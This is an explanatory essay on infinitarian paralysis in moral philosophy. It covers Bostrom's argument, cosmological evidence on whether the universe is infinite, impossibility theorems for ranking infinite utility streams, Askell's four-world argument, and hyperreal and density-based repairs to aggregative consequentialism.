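# Infinitarian paralysis: whether acts can matter morally in an infinite world

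## Why an infinite world seems to make every act equal

Infinitarian paralysis is a problem in ethics that arises if the world contains an infinite amount of what matters morally. Many moral theories judge an act by the difference it makes to the total amount of good and bad in the world. If both totals are already infinite, nothing a person can do seems to change them, so such theories rank no act above any other, not even ending world hunger above causing a famine. Nick Bostrom named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), which had circulated as a preprint since 2003.

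The theories at risk are mostly versions of aggregative consequentialism, which holds that acts are right or wrong because of their effect on the world's value, and that this value is the sum (or something like the sum) of the values of the world's parts. Philosophers call these parts "locations" of value. They may be people, experiences, moments or regions of space-time, depending on the theory.

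An ordinal ranking of worlds shows only which of two worlds is better. Cardinal values also show how much better it is, which anyone unsure how an act will turn out needs to know. The usual rule under such uncertainty is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives counts for as much as saving ten lives for certain.

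Bostrom divides the standard theory into four rules. A value rule lists what is good or bad and how much each instance counts. A domain rule specifies where these instances count, by default the entire cosmos. An aggregation rule combines the local values, by default by adding them, and a selection rule identifies the right acts, by default those with the highest expected value. Bostrom's own repairs all change one or more of the last three rules. Changing the value rule would not help, because any plausible candidate for the good, such as pleasure, virtue or democratic government, occurs infinitely often in an infinite world of the relevant kind.

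### The argument

Under an aggregative theory, an act's importance depends on the absolute difference it makes to the total value in the world. In a finite world, that difference is the same however large the total is. Suppose that a hundred thousand other planets had holocausts of their own. The human one would then be a tiny fraction of all suffering, but it would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total.

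Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of at most −ε. This threshold excludes worlds whose values shrink toward zero, which can have a finite total. For example, infinitely many locations worth 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, and improving one of them by 1 would raise the total to 3. By contrast, infinitely many positive values that never fall below a fixed amount above zero add up to more than any finite number.

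If value adds up, a canonically infinite world contains an infinite quantity of good and an infinite quantity of bad. A human being can add or remove only a finite quantity of either. In cardinal arithmetic, which deals with the sizes of infinite collections, adding or subtracting a finite quantity leaves an infinite one unchanged. If you remove the first million numbers from the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rest still pair off one to one with the full list, 1,000,001 with 1, 1,000,002 with 2, without end. So no human act changes either total, whether it causes another holocaust or prevents one. Bostrom regards this as about as clear a refutation of a moral theory as any implication short of a contradiction could be.

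Subtracting the bad from the good gives no definite total when there are infinite amounts of both. Suppose infinitely many locations are worth +1 and infinitely many are worth −1. If they are grouped as (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …, every bracket is worth 1 and the sum goes to plus infinity, but if they are grouped as (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + …, it goes to minus infinity. Both groupings use every location, since neither supply runs out. Putting three +1s first and pairing the rest as (1 − 1) gives 3, and the same method can give any whole number. Plain addition gives no reason to prefer one grouping, so the quantity that people ought to maximise, according to the theory, is undefined.

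Doubt about whether the world is infinite gives no shelter either. Suppose a relief project would save a million lives, and someone gives a probability *p* of one in a billion to the world being canonically infinite. The expected amount of good is then

(1 − *p*) × (a finite amount that includes the million lives) + *p* × ∞.

For any *p* above zero, the last term is infinite, so the expected amount of good is infinite whether or not the project goes ahead. The expected amount of bad is infinite for the same reason, and the expected balance is undefined because one of its terms is undefined. Only a credence (a degree of belief) of exactly zero would restore the ordinary calculation, and nobody has evidence that would justify that. Amanda Askell (2018) also holds, in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, that many of the problems affect ethical decisions even when the credence is extremely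 low.

The project does make a difference of a million lives, which is a natural objection to this conclusion. But the standard theory compares the totals of whole worlds, so judging acts by the difference they make means changing the theory. This is one of the changes Bostrom considers, and it has problems of its own.

### The range of theories at risk

The problem applies most plainly to classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, and counting a broader list of goods doesn't remove it. Average utilitarianism has a different problem, even though an average can be finite when the total is infinite. A benefit of size *b* to one person in a population of *N* raises the average by *b*/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows without limit. Views that mix total and average have both problems. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, but it still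 adds up the weighted benefits, and an infinite weighted total is no easier to change than an infinite unweighted one.

The problem also affects views other than consequentialism. Many people think that a person has special duties to family, must respect certain prohibitions, and should otherwise try to increase well-being. In a canonically infinite world, the last part of this view gives no guidance. Bostrom notes that whether the rest still gives sensible guidance depends on how the parts of the view fit together. The problem also arises for G. E. Moore's idea that value belongs to "organic unities", wholes whose worth may differ from the sum of their parts. If the wholes are societies or planets, there may be infinitely many of them. If the only whole is the universe, it is unclear that anyone could alter its value by changing so small a piece of it. Theories in which aggregate value plays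 no role avoid the problem, as do practical tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis, provided that their users consider only a bounded set of effects.

In his wager, Blaise Pascal argued that heaven is infinitely good, so any chance of it outweighs every finite pleasure. A person can reply that they do not want heaven infinitely much. If what is rational for someone depends on their preferences, turning down the wager shows only that their preference for heaven is finite. Someone who holds that value adds up has no such reply about an infinite world, because its infinite value follows from adding up infinitely many locations whose value exceeds some fixed positive amount, whatever anyone wants. To deny that the value is infinite, they would have to give up the view that a world's value is the aggregate of its parts. This is why Bostrom thinks the infinite is a more serious problem for ethics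 than for prudence.

### The cosmological premise

This problem would be only theoretical if we knew the world was finite. Bostrom thought it was probably infinite, based on cosmological data. In the standard Big Bang model, space can be closed, flat or open. If it has the simplest overall shape, closed space is finite and flat or open space is infinite. The data pointed to flat or open space. The observable universe is finite in any case, but it is only the part that could have affected us. Inferring from such data that there are infinitely many people takes three steps, some less certain than others.

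Cosmologists describe the curvature of space by a number, Ωk, which is zero if space is flat, negative if it is closed and positive if it is open. Much of the recent evidence combines the microwave background, the afterglow of the hot early universe, with a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). *SPT-3G D1* (2025) did this with new data from the South Pole Telescope. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) and *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) both drew more information from the galaxy map. They also tried letting dark energy, which drives the present acceleration of the expansion, change over time. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) combined DESI with exploding stars instead of the microwave background.

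| Analysis | Data | Ωk |
|---|---|---|
| *SPT-3G D1* | Microwave background alone | −0.0085 ± 0.0048 |
| *SPT-3G D1* | Microwave background and DESI | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 |
| *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* | DESI without the microwave background | 0.007 ± 0.024 |
| *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* | Microwave background and DESI | 0.0028 ± 0.0011 |
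| *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* | The same, with changing dark energy | 0.0001 (+0.0015, −0.0017) |
| Chudaykin and colleagues | Microwave background and DESI | 0.0030 ± 0.0011 |
| Chudaykin and colleagues | The same plus supernovae, with changing dark energy | 0.0017 ± 0.0013 |
| Turner and colleagues | Supernovae and DESI | 0.22 to 0.33, with errors of 0.10 to 0.15 |

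The combined data slightly favour an open universe, by two to three standard deviations, but the preference mostly disappears if dark energy is allowed to vary. I would not rely much on this result, and neither do the cosmologists. Turner and colleagues describe confusion about the observational status of curvature, and one of their three supernova samples switched to favouring a closed universe when they excluded the nearer supernovae.

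An open space would serve Bostrom's argument as well as a flat one, so the question is whether space might be slightly closed. No measurement of the curvature parameter, Ωk, that is centred near zero can rule that out. Irregularities as large as the observable region imitate curvature, and according to *Spatial curvature endgame* (2016) they limit the precision of any measurement to about 0.000015. Distinguishing a flat model from a curved one becomes hopeless even before that limit, once the magnitude of Ωk falls to around 0.0001. A closed universe with that curvature would still be finite, with a radius of curvature of about 1.4 trillion light years. Inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first moments, should have reduced curvature to well below what instruments can now detect. If it pushed the magnitude of Ωk below 0.0001, measurements will not be able to settle the question.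 *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009) put the probability of an infinite universe between 67% and 98% on the data of the time, depending on the starting assumptions.

Flat space can be finite. If we treat the left edge of a flat sheet as the same line as its right edge, and the top as the same line as the bottom, the sheet stays flat everywhere, but a traveller who goes straight across it comes back to the start. The three-dimensional version is called a 3-torus. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls it a long-standing misconception that curvature determines whether space is finite. Flat space has eighteen possible topologies (overall forms), and only one of them has no such loops. Negatively curved ("open") space can also close on itself. Einstein's equations do little to settle which topology space has, because they govern geometry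 locally.

The remaining way to investigate whether space is infinite is by observation. The microwave background reaches us from a sphere centred on us. If the shortest loop around space through our position were shorter than the sphere's diameter, the sphere would overlap its own copy, and the same circle of hot and cold spots would appear in two places on the sky. Searches of data from the WMAP satellite found no such pair, so the loop must be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter. Copi and colleagues think future data might extend the search to about 1.2 diameters. A matched pair would prove space finite in at least one direction, but finding none cannot prove it infinite, since the loop may be longer than anyone can see.

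Inflation could make the universe infinite regardless of the shape of space. In many models, it stops in some places, leaving pocket universes like ours, but continues forever elsewhere. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) gives an exact condition for this. Each "e-fold" of expansion multiplies lengths by about 2.7 and volumes by about 20, so inflation is eternal if, in the long run, the fraction of space still inflating shrinks by no more than a factor of 20 per e-fold. Even a finite patch then produces pocket universes forever. Askell considers inflation perhaps the most compelling evidence for an infinite universe.

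This evidence is still indirect. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) reports an argument by Tom Banks that eternal inflation conflicts with quantum gravity, and a model in which inflation looks eternal from within but stops after more than 400 e-folds. If inflation starts from a finite patch, that model gives an enormous but finite volume. According to *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026), the problem of drawing unambiguous predictions from eternal inflation is unsolved. It arises for much the same reason as the undefined sums, which is that proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order of counting.

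Infinite space doesn't guarantee infinitely many people, since all the stars might lie in one finite region. Askell's condition is that a large enough finite region has a positive, non-infinitesimal chance of producing agents. Suppose this chance is *q* in each region and the regions develop independently. The probability that *n* regions all stay empty is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to zero as *n* grows. The same reasoning applies to the regions that remain after any finite number are set aside, so with probability one, infinitely many regions will have inhabitants. By the same argument, there will be infinitely many happy inhabitants and infinitely many miserable ones.

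*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* uses this reasoning to reach a stronger conclusion, that every possible history occurs infinitely often. It adds a premise from Garriga and Vilenkin's *Many worlds in one* (2001), that a region has only finitely many possible histories. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) denies that current physics strictly implies such repetition. Bostrom can accept this, because his argument requires only infinitely many lives above the threshold and infinitely many below it, not duplicates. But it also assumes that conditions beyond the horizon resemble conditions here, which no observation can check.

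The last of these three steps seems the safest, and the step from flat to infinite the weakest. But the argument from expected value needs only a nonzero probability that the world is infinite. Even if matched circles in next year's data made an infinite world less likely, anyone who gave eternal inflation any chance would still face the same infinite term in the sum.

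## Ranking infinite worlds: rules and impossibility theorems, 1965 to 2026

If infinite totals cannot rank worlds, we can try comparing worlds location by location. Economists were doing this long before Bostrom named the paralysis, because a policy with no end date raises the same problem. Two savings plans may both yield infinite total benefits even if one is better for every generation. Most of the economists' work starts from two principles that seem unproblematic in a finite world.

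The Pareto principle applies to worlds that have the same locations. If one world is better at some locations and worse at none, it is the better world. Anonymity is an impartiality principle under which swapping welfare levels between locations doesn't change a world's value.

In an infinite world the two principles can conflict. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write 1 for a happy person and 0 for an unhappy one. In one world every fourth person is happy, and in the other every second person is:

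- 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …
- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Everyone who is happy in the first world is also happy in the second, and persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are happy only in the second. By Pareto, the second world is better. But we can turn the first world into the second by swapping welfare levels. Person 2 takes the level of person 4, person 4 takes that of person 8, person 6 takes that of person 12, and so on, while the odd-numbered people share out the infinitely many zeros. If anonymity covers infinitely many swaps (full anonymity), the two worlds are equally good.

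Most theorists respond by keeping Pareto and adopting finite anonymity, which allows only finitely many swaps. These two principles cannot conflict, because when finitely many people exchange welfare levels, their total welfare stays the same. If anyone gains, someone else loses, so Pareto does not apply.

### The economists' theorems

Economists usually represent a possible future as an infinite "utility stream", with one number for the welfare of each generation, and apply Pareto and anonymity to generations. They ask whether any ranking of streams can satisfy Pareto, finite anonymity and some further desirable property. A ranking is complete if, for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.

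Peter Diamond (1965) added continuity, the idea that tiny changes to a stream should not make its rank jump. If a sequence of streams gets ever closer to a stream *x*, and each is at least as good as *y*, then *x* should be at least as good as *y*. What this requires depends on how distance is measured, and Diamond used the largest gap between two streams in any one generation (strictly, the least upper bound of the gaps). With this measure, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together.

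Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1980) showed that complete rankings can satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity if they need not be continuous. These rankings are even continuous under a stricter standard of closeness, though Askell notes that critics have criticized that standard as too strict to be of much use.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) then proved, without assuming continuity, that no such ranking can take the form of a formula that gives each stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers. One proof uses only the levels 0 and 1. Let *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, let the stream *x*(*r*) give generation *n* a 1 if *q*ₙ is below *r*, and a 0 otherwise. If a single 0 in *x*(*r*) is raised to a 1, the improved stream gets a higher number by Pareto, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. For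 any *s* larger than *r*, the stream *x*(*s*) has infinitely many more 1s than *x*(*r*), so after at most one swap it beats the improved stream as well. The gap for *s* therefore lies entirely above the gap for *r*. Every real number between 0 and 1 would need a separate gap, and every gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such formula exists.

A ranking can be useful without being numerical, but only if we can say what it is. Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) independently proved that some such assumption is unavoidable, so no complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity can be explicitly described. Askell repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, which likens proofs of this kind to announcing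 a treasure without disclosing where it is.

Weakening Pareto makes an explicit formula possible for some sets of welfare levels. The weaker axiom in Dubey and Laguzzi's *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) requires one stream to rank above another only when it is no worse in any generation and strictly better in all but finitely many. They proved that a real-valued formula can satisfy this axiom and finite anonymity exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition, but the full range of numbers between 0 and 1 does not, because it contains …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, …. When the condition is not met, any complete ranking that satisfies both axioms is again impossible to construct.

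For welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, their formula first compares how many generations are at level 1 and ranks the stream with fewer higher. If the counts are equal, it compares level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that occurs infinitely often. Because only the number of generations at each level matters, the formula satisfies even full anonymity. But it is a poor substitute for adding up welfare, since it ranks a stream with one generation at 1 and all the others at 100 below a stream with every generation at 2. The original paralysis also remains when infinitely many generations are at the lowest level, because improving the lives of finitely many of them does not change the stream's rank.

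### Overtaking, catching-up and expansionism

The other way out is to give up completeness and look for explicit rules that rank as many worlds as possible. Two well-known rules, which Hiroshi Atsumi, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and David Gale developed in the 1960s, subtract one stream from another generation by generation and keep a running total of the differences. Under the overtaking rule, the first stream is better if the running total is positive from some generation onward, and the streams are equally good if it is zero from some generation onward. Under the catching-up rule, the first stream is at least as good if the running total eventually stays above every negative number, however close to zero. These examples come from Askell:

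| First stream | Second stream | Running total, first minus second | Overtaking | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 1, 1, 1, … | −1, 0, 1, 2, … | First is better | First is better |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | No ranking | First is better |
| 1, 3, 0, 1, 3, 0, … | 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, … | −1, 2, 0, −1, 2, 0, … | No ranking | No ranking |

The catching-up verdict in the middle row is hard to defend because it reverses if we delete the first generation from both streams. The running total then becomes −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. Overtaking avoids this reversal by ranking fewer pairs. Both rules also need the locations to come in an order, as generations do and people don't.

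Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan (1997) proposed principles for locations of any kind, which Bostrom restates in simplified form. One of them compares the total value of two worlds over finite sets of locations. A world is better if every finite set can be expanded into a finite set over which that world has more value, and it still has more after any further finite expansion. Suppose one world has values 2, 2, 2, … and another has 1, 3, 1, 1, …. The second world is ahead by 1 over the second location alone, but adding any other location makes the totals equal. Adding one more location puts the first world ahead by 1, and each further location increases its lead. The first world is therefore better, even though it is worse at one location, and this result doesn't depend on the order of the locations.

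This principle cannot rank 3, 2, 3, 2, … against 4, 0, 4, 0, …, because the second world stays ahead in a set that grows by adding only odd-numbered locations. Vallentyne and Kagan therefore added a stronger principle for locations with a natural order, such as times or places, which considers only bounded, connected regions. If the locations are days, the running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, … for the first world and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, … for the second, so the first is ahead from the fourth day onward. The first world would be better even if the days had no beginning, because it has more value in any unbroken stretch of at least four days. Comparing worlds by the value inside a growing region is now known as expansionism. Bostrom calls the wider family of such rules the extensionist program.

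Expansionism still fails to rank some pairs of worlds. In one example, an endless row of locations that starts on the left is followed by another endless row that finishes on the right. One world has 2 everywhere in the left row and 1 everywhere in the right row. Another has 1 everywhere, except for a single 2 near the right-hand end. The first world is better at infinitely many locations and worse at only one, so it seems better overall. But a region that grows outward from the single 2 never reaches the left row, so the principle gives no ranking.

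A deeper objection to expansionism involves Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each. Suppose the guests' welfare, room by room, is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. The guests with welfare 1 then move into rooms 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, …, and the guests with welfare 0 move into rooms 3, 6, 9, …. Every guest still has a room and nobody new has arrived, but the pattern is now 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. According to expansionism, the world has improved, although nobody's welfare has changed.

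Bostrom thinks this conflicts directly with classical utilitarianism, which gives no moral importance in itself to where people live. He allows that a utilitarian might accept this as a small concession to the strangeness of infinity. A utilitarian could instead fall back on the principle that ignores order, but would then lose many of the rankings.

### Persons or times as locations

Whether the guests' move matters depends on whether we treat rooms or guests as the locations of value. This choice doesn't affect the total in a finite world, but it can reverse a ranking of infinite worlds, even if we use only Pareto.

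Askell compares two policies. Under policy A, three people live in each generation, each with a welfare of 1. Under policy B the same people exist, but only one lives in each generation, with a welfare of 2. (This is possible if everyone grows from a frozen embryo that can be stored as long as necessary.) Policy A is better for every generation, with a total welfare of 3 against 2, but policy B is better for every person who will ever live.

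In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) adapts an older example by James Cain to make the same point. In a world called Ordeal, one person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good. The first person's welfare is −2 and then 4, the second person's −8 and then 16, the third person's −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is worth living overall. But each person's good period coincides with the next person's bad period, which outweighs it, so the total in every period is negative. If times are the locations, Ordeal is worse than a world in which everyone has a welfare of zero throughout, which most people find hard to believe.

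Expansionism faces the same problem with space. Askell imagines infinitely many islands with four people on each, and divides the population into three infinite groups, X, Y and Z. In a world called Balmy, each island has three members of X and one member of either Y or Z. In a world called Blustery, the same people live on different islands, each of which has three members of Z and one member of either X or Y.

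| World | Group X | Group Y | Group Z | Happy people per island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmy | Happy | Miserable | Miserable | 3 of 4 |
| Blustery | Happy | Happy | Miserable | 1 of 4 |

Balmy's lead grows as a region expands to take in more islands, so expansionism ranks it higher. But nobody is better off in Balmy, and everyone in Y is worse off. Askell considers this a convincing refutation of expansionism, because ethics is about people's welfare, not how it is spread over space and time. Frank Arntzenius, who defended a version of expansionism in 2014, recognised the conflict with Pareto and preferred to treat such cases as indeterminate.

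Askell's main argument also rules out the compromise of using expansionism only for worlds that Pareto cannot rank, such as worlds with no people in common.

### Askell's four-world argument

The argument rests on four axioms. Two are Pareto, applied to people, and transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The permutation principle is that people in any pair of worlds could trade places, each taking over someone else's entire role in both worlds, and the result would be another possible pair. The last axiom, qualitativeness, is that such a trade does not change the ranking, because the ranking depends on what the lives are like and how the two worlds are related, not on who lives them.

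Askell's axioms require a weaker form of impartiality than full anonymity, which makes a world exactly as good as a rearranged copy of it. Her axioms require only that two worlds be ranked in the same order as their copies when the same rearrangement produced both copies. This weaker requirement is why her axioms are consistent with Pareto.

Take three infinite groups of people, A, B and C. In w1 their welfare levels are 1, 3 and 7, and in w2 they are 7, 4 and 1. Split A into two infinite halves, A1 and A2. Now let the people in A2 trade places with the people in C, which is possible because both groups are infinite. This turns w1 into w3 and w2 into w4:

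| Group | Welfare in w1 | Welfare in w2 | Welfare in w3 | Welfare in w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose that w1 is at least as good as w2. By Pareto, w2 is better than w3, since A1 and B are better off in w2 and nobody is worse off. By qualitativeness, w3 is at least as good as w4, because this pair is a copy of w1 and w2. By Pareto again, w4 is better than w1, since A1 and B gain and nobody loses. It follows by transitivity that w1 is better than itself, which is impossible. So w1 is not at least as good as w2.

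Assuming instead that w2 is at least as good as w1 also leads to a circle. We can split C into C1 and C2, then make a copy of each world in which A trades places with C2 and B with C1. In the order A, B, C1, C2, the values are 1, 3, 7, 7 in w1 and 7, 4, 1, 1 in w2. They are 7, 7, 3, 1 in the copy of w1 and 1, 1, 4, 7 in the copy of w2. By Pareto, w1 is better than the copy of w2, and the copy of w1 is better than w2, which completes the circle. Neither world is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable.

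The result covers many other pairs. Suppose two worlds have countably many people each and no one in common. If both have infinitely many people at the same lowest level and infinitely many at the same highest level, they are incomparable, whatever the levels in between. This includes a version of the island worlds in which the two worlds have separate populations, one with three happy people on every island and the other with only one, so the compromise fails. Askell concludes that incomparability between infinite worlds is the norm. The four-world argument doesn't apply to every pair, though. For example, it doesn't settle how a world with infinitely many people at 4 and infinitely many at 1 compares with a world where the levels are 3 and 2.

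Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to reject one of the axioms, and Askell argues that rejecting any of them has unwelcome consequences. Without qualitativeness, two worlds could differ in value just because one contains Barack Obama and the other contains someone exactly like him. Even then, we would not know how to use such facts to rank the island worlds. Without transitivity, we would get circular rankings, which have little to recommend them except that they avoid incomparability.

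The permutation principle is more open to dispute. Some philosophers think that a person could not have had different parents, in which case Bill Clinton could not trade places with just anyone. Askell replies that such swaps are at least logically possible, and that it would be strange if two worlds were comparable only because of facts about parentage. To save completeness, a critic would also have to show that suitable swaps are *never* possible, which seems a strong claim about the island worlds.

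The most serious challenge is to Pareto itself. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero imagine an infinite football team with one player at every whole-number level of talent, positive and negative, each wearing their level on their shirt. Training raises every player by one level. If the players then passed their shirts along the line, every number would again be correct. The team has the same range of talent as before, so Hamkins and Montero conclude that it is no better. Askell answers that each player would rather be on the trained team, which is a strong reason to call it better. Luc Van Liedekerke and Lauwers suggested a milder change to Pareto, under which an improvement makes a world better only if it reaches a large enough infinite group. But then helping any finite number of people would not make the world better, and aggregative consequentialism would again face infinitarian paralysis.

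### How much an impartial ranking can compare

Jonsson tries to avoid most of the incomparability by changing the locations to "people at times", where a person at a time is whoever is born at that time, not a specific individual. This change is motivated by Derek Parfit's observation that policies affect who will exist. Suppose conserving a resource gives every generation a welfare of 2, while using it up gives 3 to the first two generations and 1 to all the rest. After a century or two the two futures would share no people, so Pareto over persons cannot compare them, and neither can Vallentyne and Kagan's order-free principle if people are the locations. If we match whoever is born in each period under one policy with whoever is born then under the other, the order-free principle ranks conservation higher.

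This is an attractive answer for the conservation case, and it gives the intuitive verdict on Ordeal. But, as Jonsson acknowledges, it can conflict with Pareto over persons. It also gives moral weight to the order in which people are born, which Askell finds quite implausible. And if infinitely many people are born at once, as they may be in an infinite universe, the order of births does not determine whom to match with whom.

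In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) accept incompleteness and ask how much of it is unavoidable. They assume a fixed, countably infinite population with no order. Their impartiality axiom, permutation invariance, is close to Askell's. It says that rearranging the people in two worlds in the same way never changes how the worlds rank. This rules out the catching-up rule, which ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping the first person with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on turns each world into the other, so neither can be better.

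They also give a shorter proof of Askell's result. Let A and B be separate infinite groups. In one world only A is happy, and in another only B is. If A and B trade places, each world becomes the other, so neither is better. Suppose they were equally good. Make a third world by taking happiness away from some of A while leaving infinitely many of them happy. By Pareto, this world is worse than the one in which all of A is happy, so it must also be worse than the one in which B is happy. But if the people in A who are still happy trade places with B, those last two worlds also become each other, so the third world would have to be both better and worse than the one in which B is happy. The first two worlds are therefore not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

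Goodman and Lederman's main theorem adds a third axiom, quasi-independence. If one world is at least as good as another, this must remain true after we mix both with a third world in the same proportions, averaging each person's welfare levels. They admit that this excludes some egalitarian views. For worlds with only finitely many different welfare levels, they prove that a single ranking satisfies all three axioms and makes every comparison that any other such ranking makes. This ranking adds up the differences in each person's welfare between the two worlds, and it applies only if the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

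This means that one world is at least as good as another in two situations. Either infinitely many people are better off in it and at most finitely many are worse off, or only finitely many people are affected and their gains are at least as large as their losses. If infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, no ranking that satisfies the three axioms can compare the worlds.

A relief project that saves a million lives and changes nothing else therefore makes the world better, even if the world is infinite. The hard cases are acts whose consequences never stop spreading. Askell points out that if inflation is eternal, even the part of the universe that our actions can affect may contain infinitely many people. If an act helps infinitely many of them and harms infinitely many others, this ranking cannot compare the resulting world with the alternative.

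## Bostrom's proposed repairs of 2011 and their later versions

Even a ranking of every pair of infinite worlds would not end the paralysis, because people rarely know which world an act will produce. Suppose one act would certainly produce the world 1, 3, 1, 1, …, while another would produce either 1, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 4, 1, 1, …. An ordinal ranking orders the three worlds, but it doesn't show how likely the best one must be for the gamble to be worth taking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal values from the gambles a person would accept. Bostrom points out that this doesn't help here, because we would already have to know which gambles over infinite worlds are morally better.

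Bostrom judges his repairs to the aggregation, domain and selection rules by four tests. A repair must end the paralysis. It should avoid fanaticism, the willingness to give up any finite good, however large and certain, for any chance, however small, of an infinite one. It should also keep the spirit of aggregative consequentialism and not distort moral reasoning in subtler ways.

Bostrom leaves open how many cases a theory has to get right. By the strictest standard, a single shocking verdict about any possible world refutes it. The most lenient standard requires only that its recommendations be sensible in the situations people are most likely to face. The unrepaired theory fails even the lenient standard, because everyone should already give some credence to the world being infinite.

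### Changing how value adds up

One way to get cardinal values is to replace the total with a density. We divide the net value inside a sphere around a point in space-time by the sphere's size, and let the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number from every starting point, that number is the world's value density. The endless row of days 3, 2, 3, 2, … has a density of 2.5 per day, and 4, 0, 4, 0, … has a density of 2. These are ordinary numbers, so we can multiply them by probabilities. A gamble that yields a density of 2.5 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise is better than a certain density of 2 if *p* is above 2/3.

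But density alone doesn't end the paralysis, because helping finitely many people leaves the density of an infinite world unchanged. Density is also undefined for a world whose values run 4, 5, 6, 7, …, and it depends on how value is arranged, as expansionism does. Because a large world with positive density is better than a small one with the same density, anyone who cares about totals would have to rank every infinite world of positive density above every finite world, which leads to fanaticism.

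Hyperreal numbers can represent finite differences between infinite totals. They include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, and they obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite number makes it larger. We can write each hyperreal as an endless sequence of real numbers. The number 5 is (5, 5, 5, …), and (1, 2, 3, …) is an infinite number, ω. It is larger than 5 because its terms are larger from the sixth place onward. The inverse of ω, (1, ½, ⅓, …), is above zero but below every positive real number. Addition and multiplication work place by place, and two sequences that differ in only finitely many places represent the same number.

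Because of this last rule, we can't simply use a world's local values as its sequence. The worlds 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … differ in one place, so they would have the same value, and we would be paralysed again. At the suggestion of the philosopher Toby Ord, Bostrom uses running totals instead:

| World | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
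| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1, … | 1, 2, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1, … | 1, 5, 6, 7, … | ω + 3 |

The totals in the third row match 3, 4, 5, 6, …, which is ω + 2, in every place but the first. The fourth row has the same value, so it doesn't matter which location gets the extra 2.

We can now solve the opening problem. The safe act is worth ω + 2. If the gamble yields ω with probability *p* and ω + 3 otherwise, its expected value is

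*p* × ω + (1 − *p*) × (ω + 3) = ω + 3 − 3*p*.

This is more than ω + 2 if *p* is below 1/3. The infinite part is the same on both sides and cancels out, which is not possible with ordinary infinity.

Comparing running totals doesn't settle which of two worlds is better when neither stays ahead. Compare a world of zeros with the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. The second world is ahead in places 1, 4, 7, …, behind in places 2, 5, 8, …, and level in places 3, 6, 9, …. To settle such cases, mathematicians use an ultrafilter, which is a way of deciding which sets of places count as "large". A set that leaves out only finitely many places is always large. If we divide the places into two sets, exactly one of them is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. So exactly one of the three sets of places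 in the example is large, but these conditions don't determine which. The second world is therefore better than the world of zeros under some ultrafilters, worse under others, and equally good under the rest.

The arbitrary choice of ultrafilter is harmless in pure mathematics, but in ethics it would determine which world we ought to bring about. No one could fully specify the chosen ultrafilter either, since its existence depends on the axiom of choice. Bostrom suggests that a defender could welcome the indeterminacy, because our intuitions about such pairs of worlds are unsettled too. But once we fix an ultrafilter, rearranging infinitely many values can change a world's value even if nobody's welfare changes.

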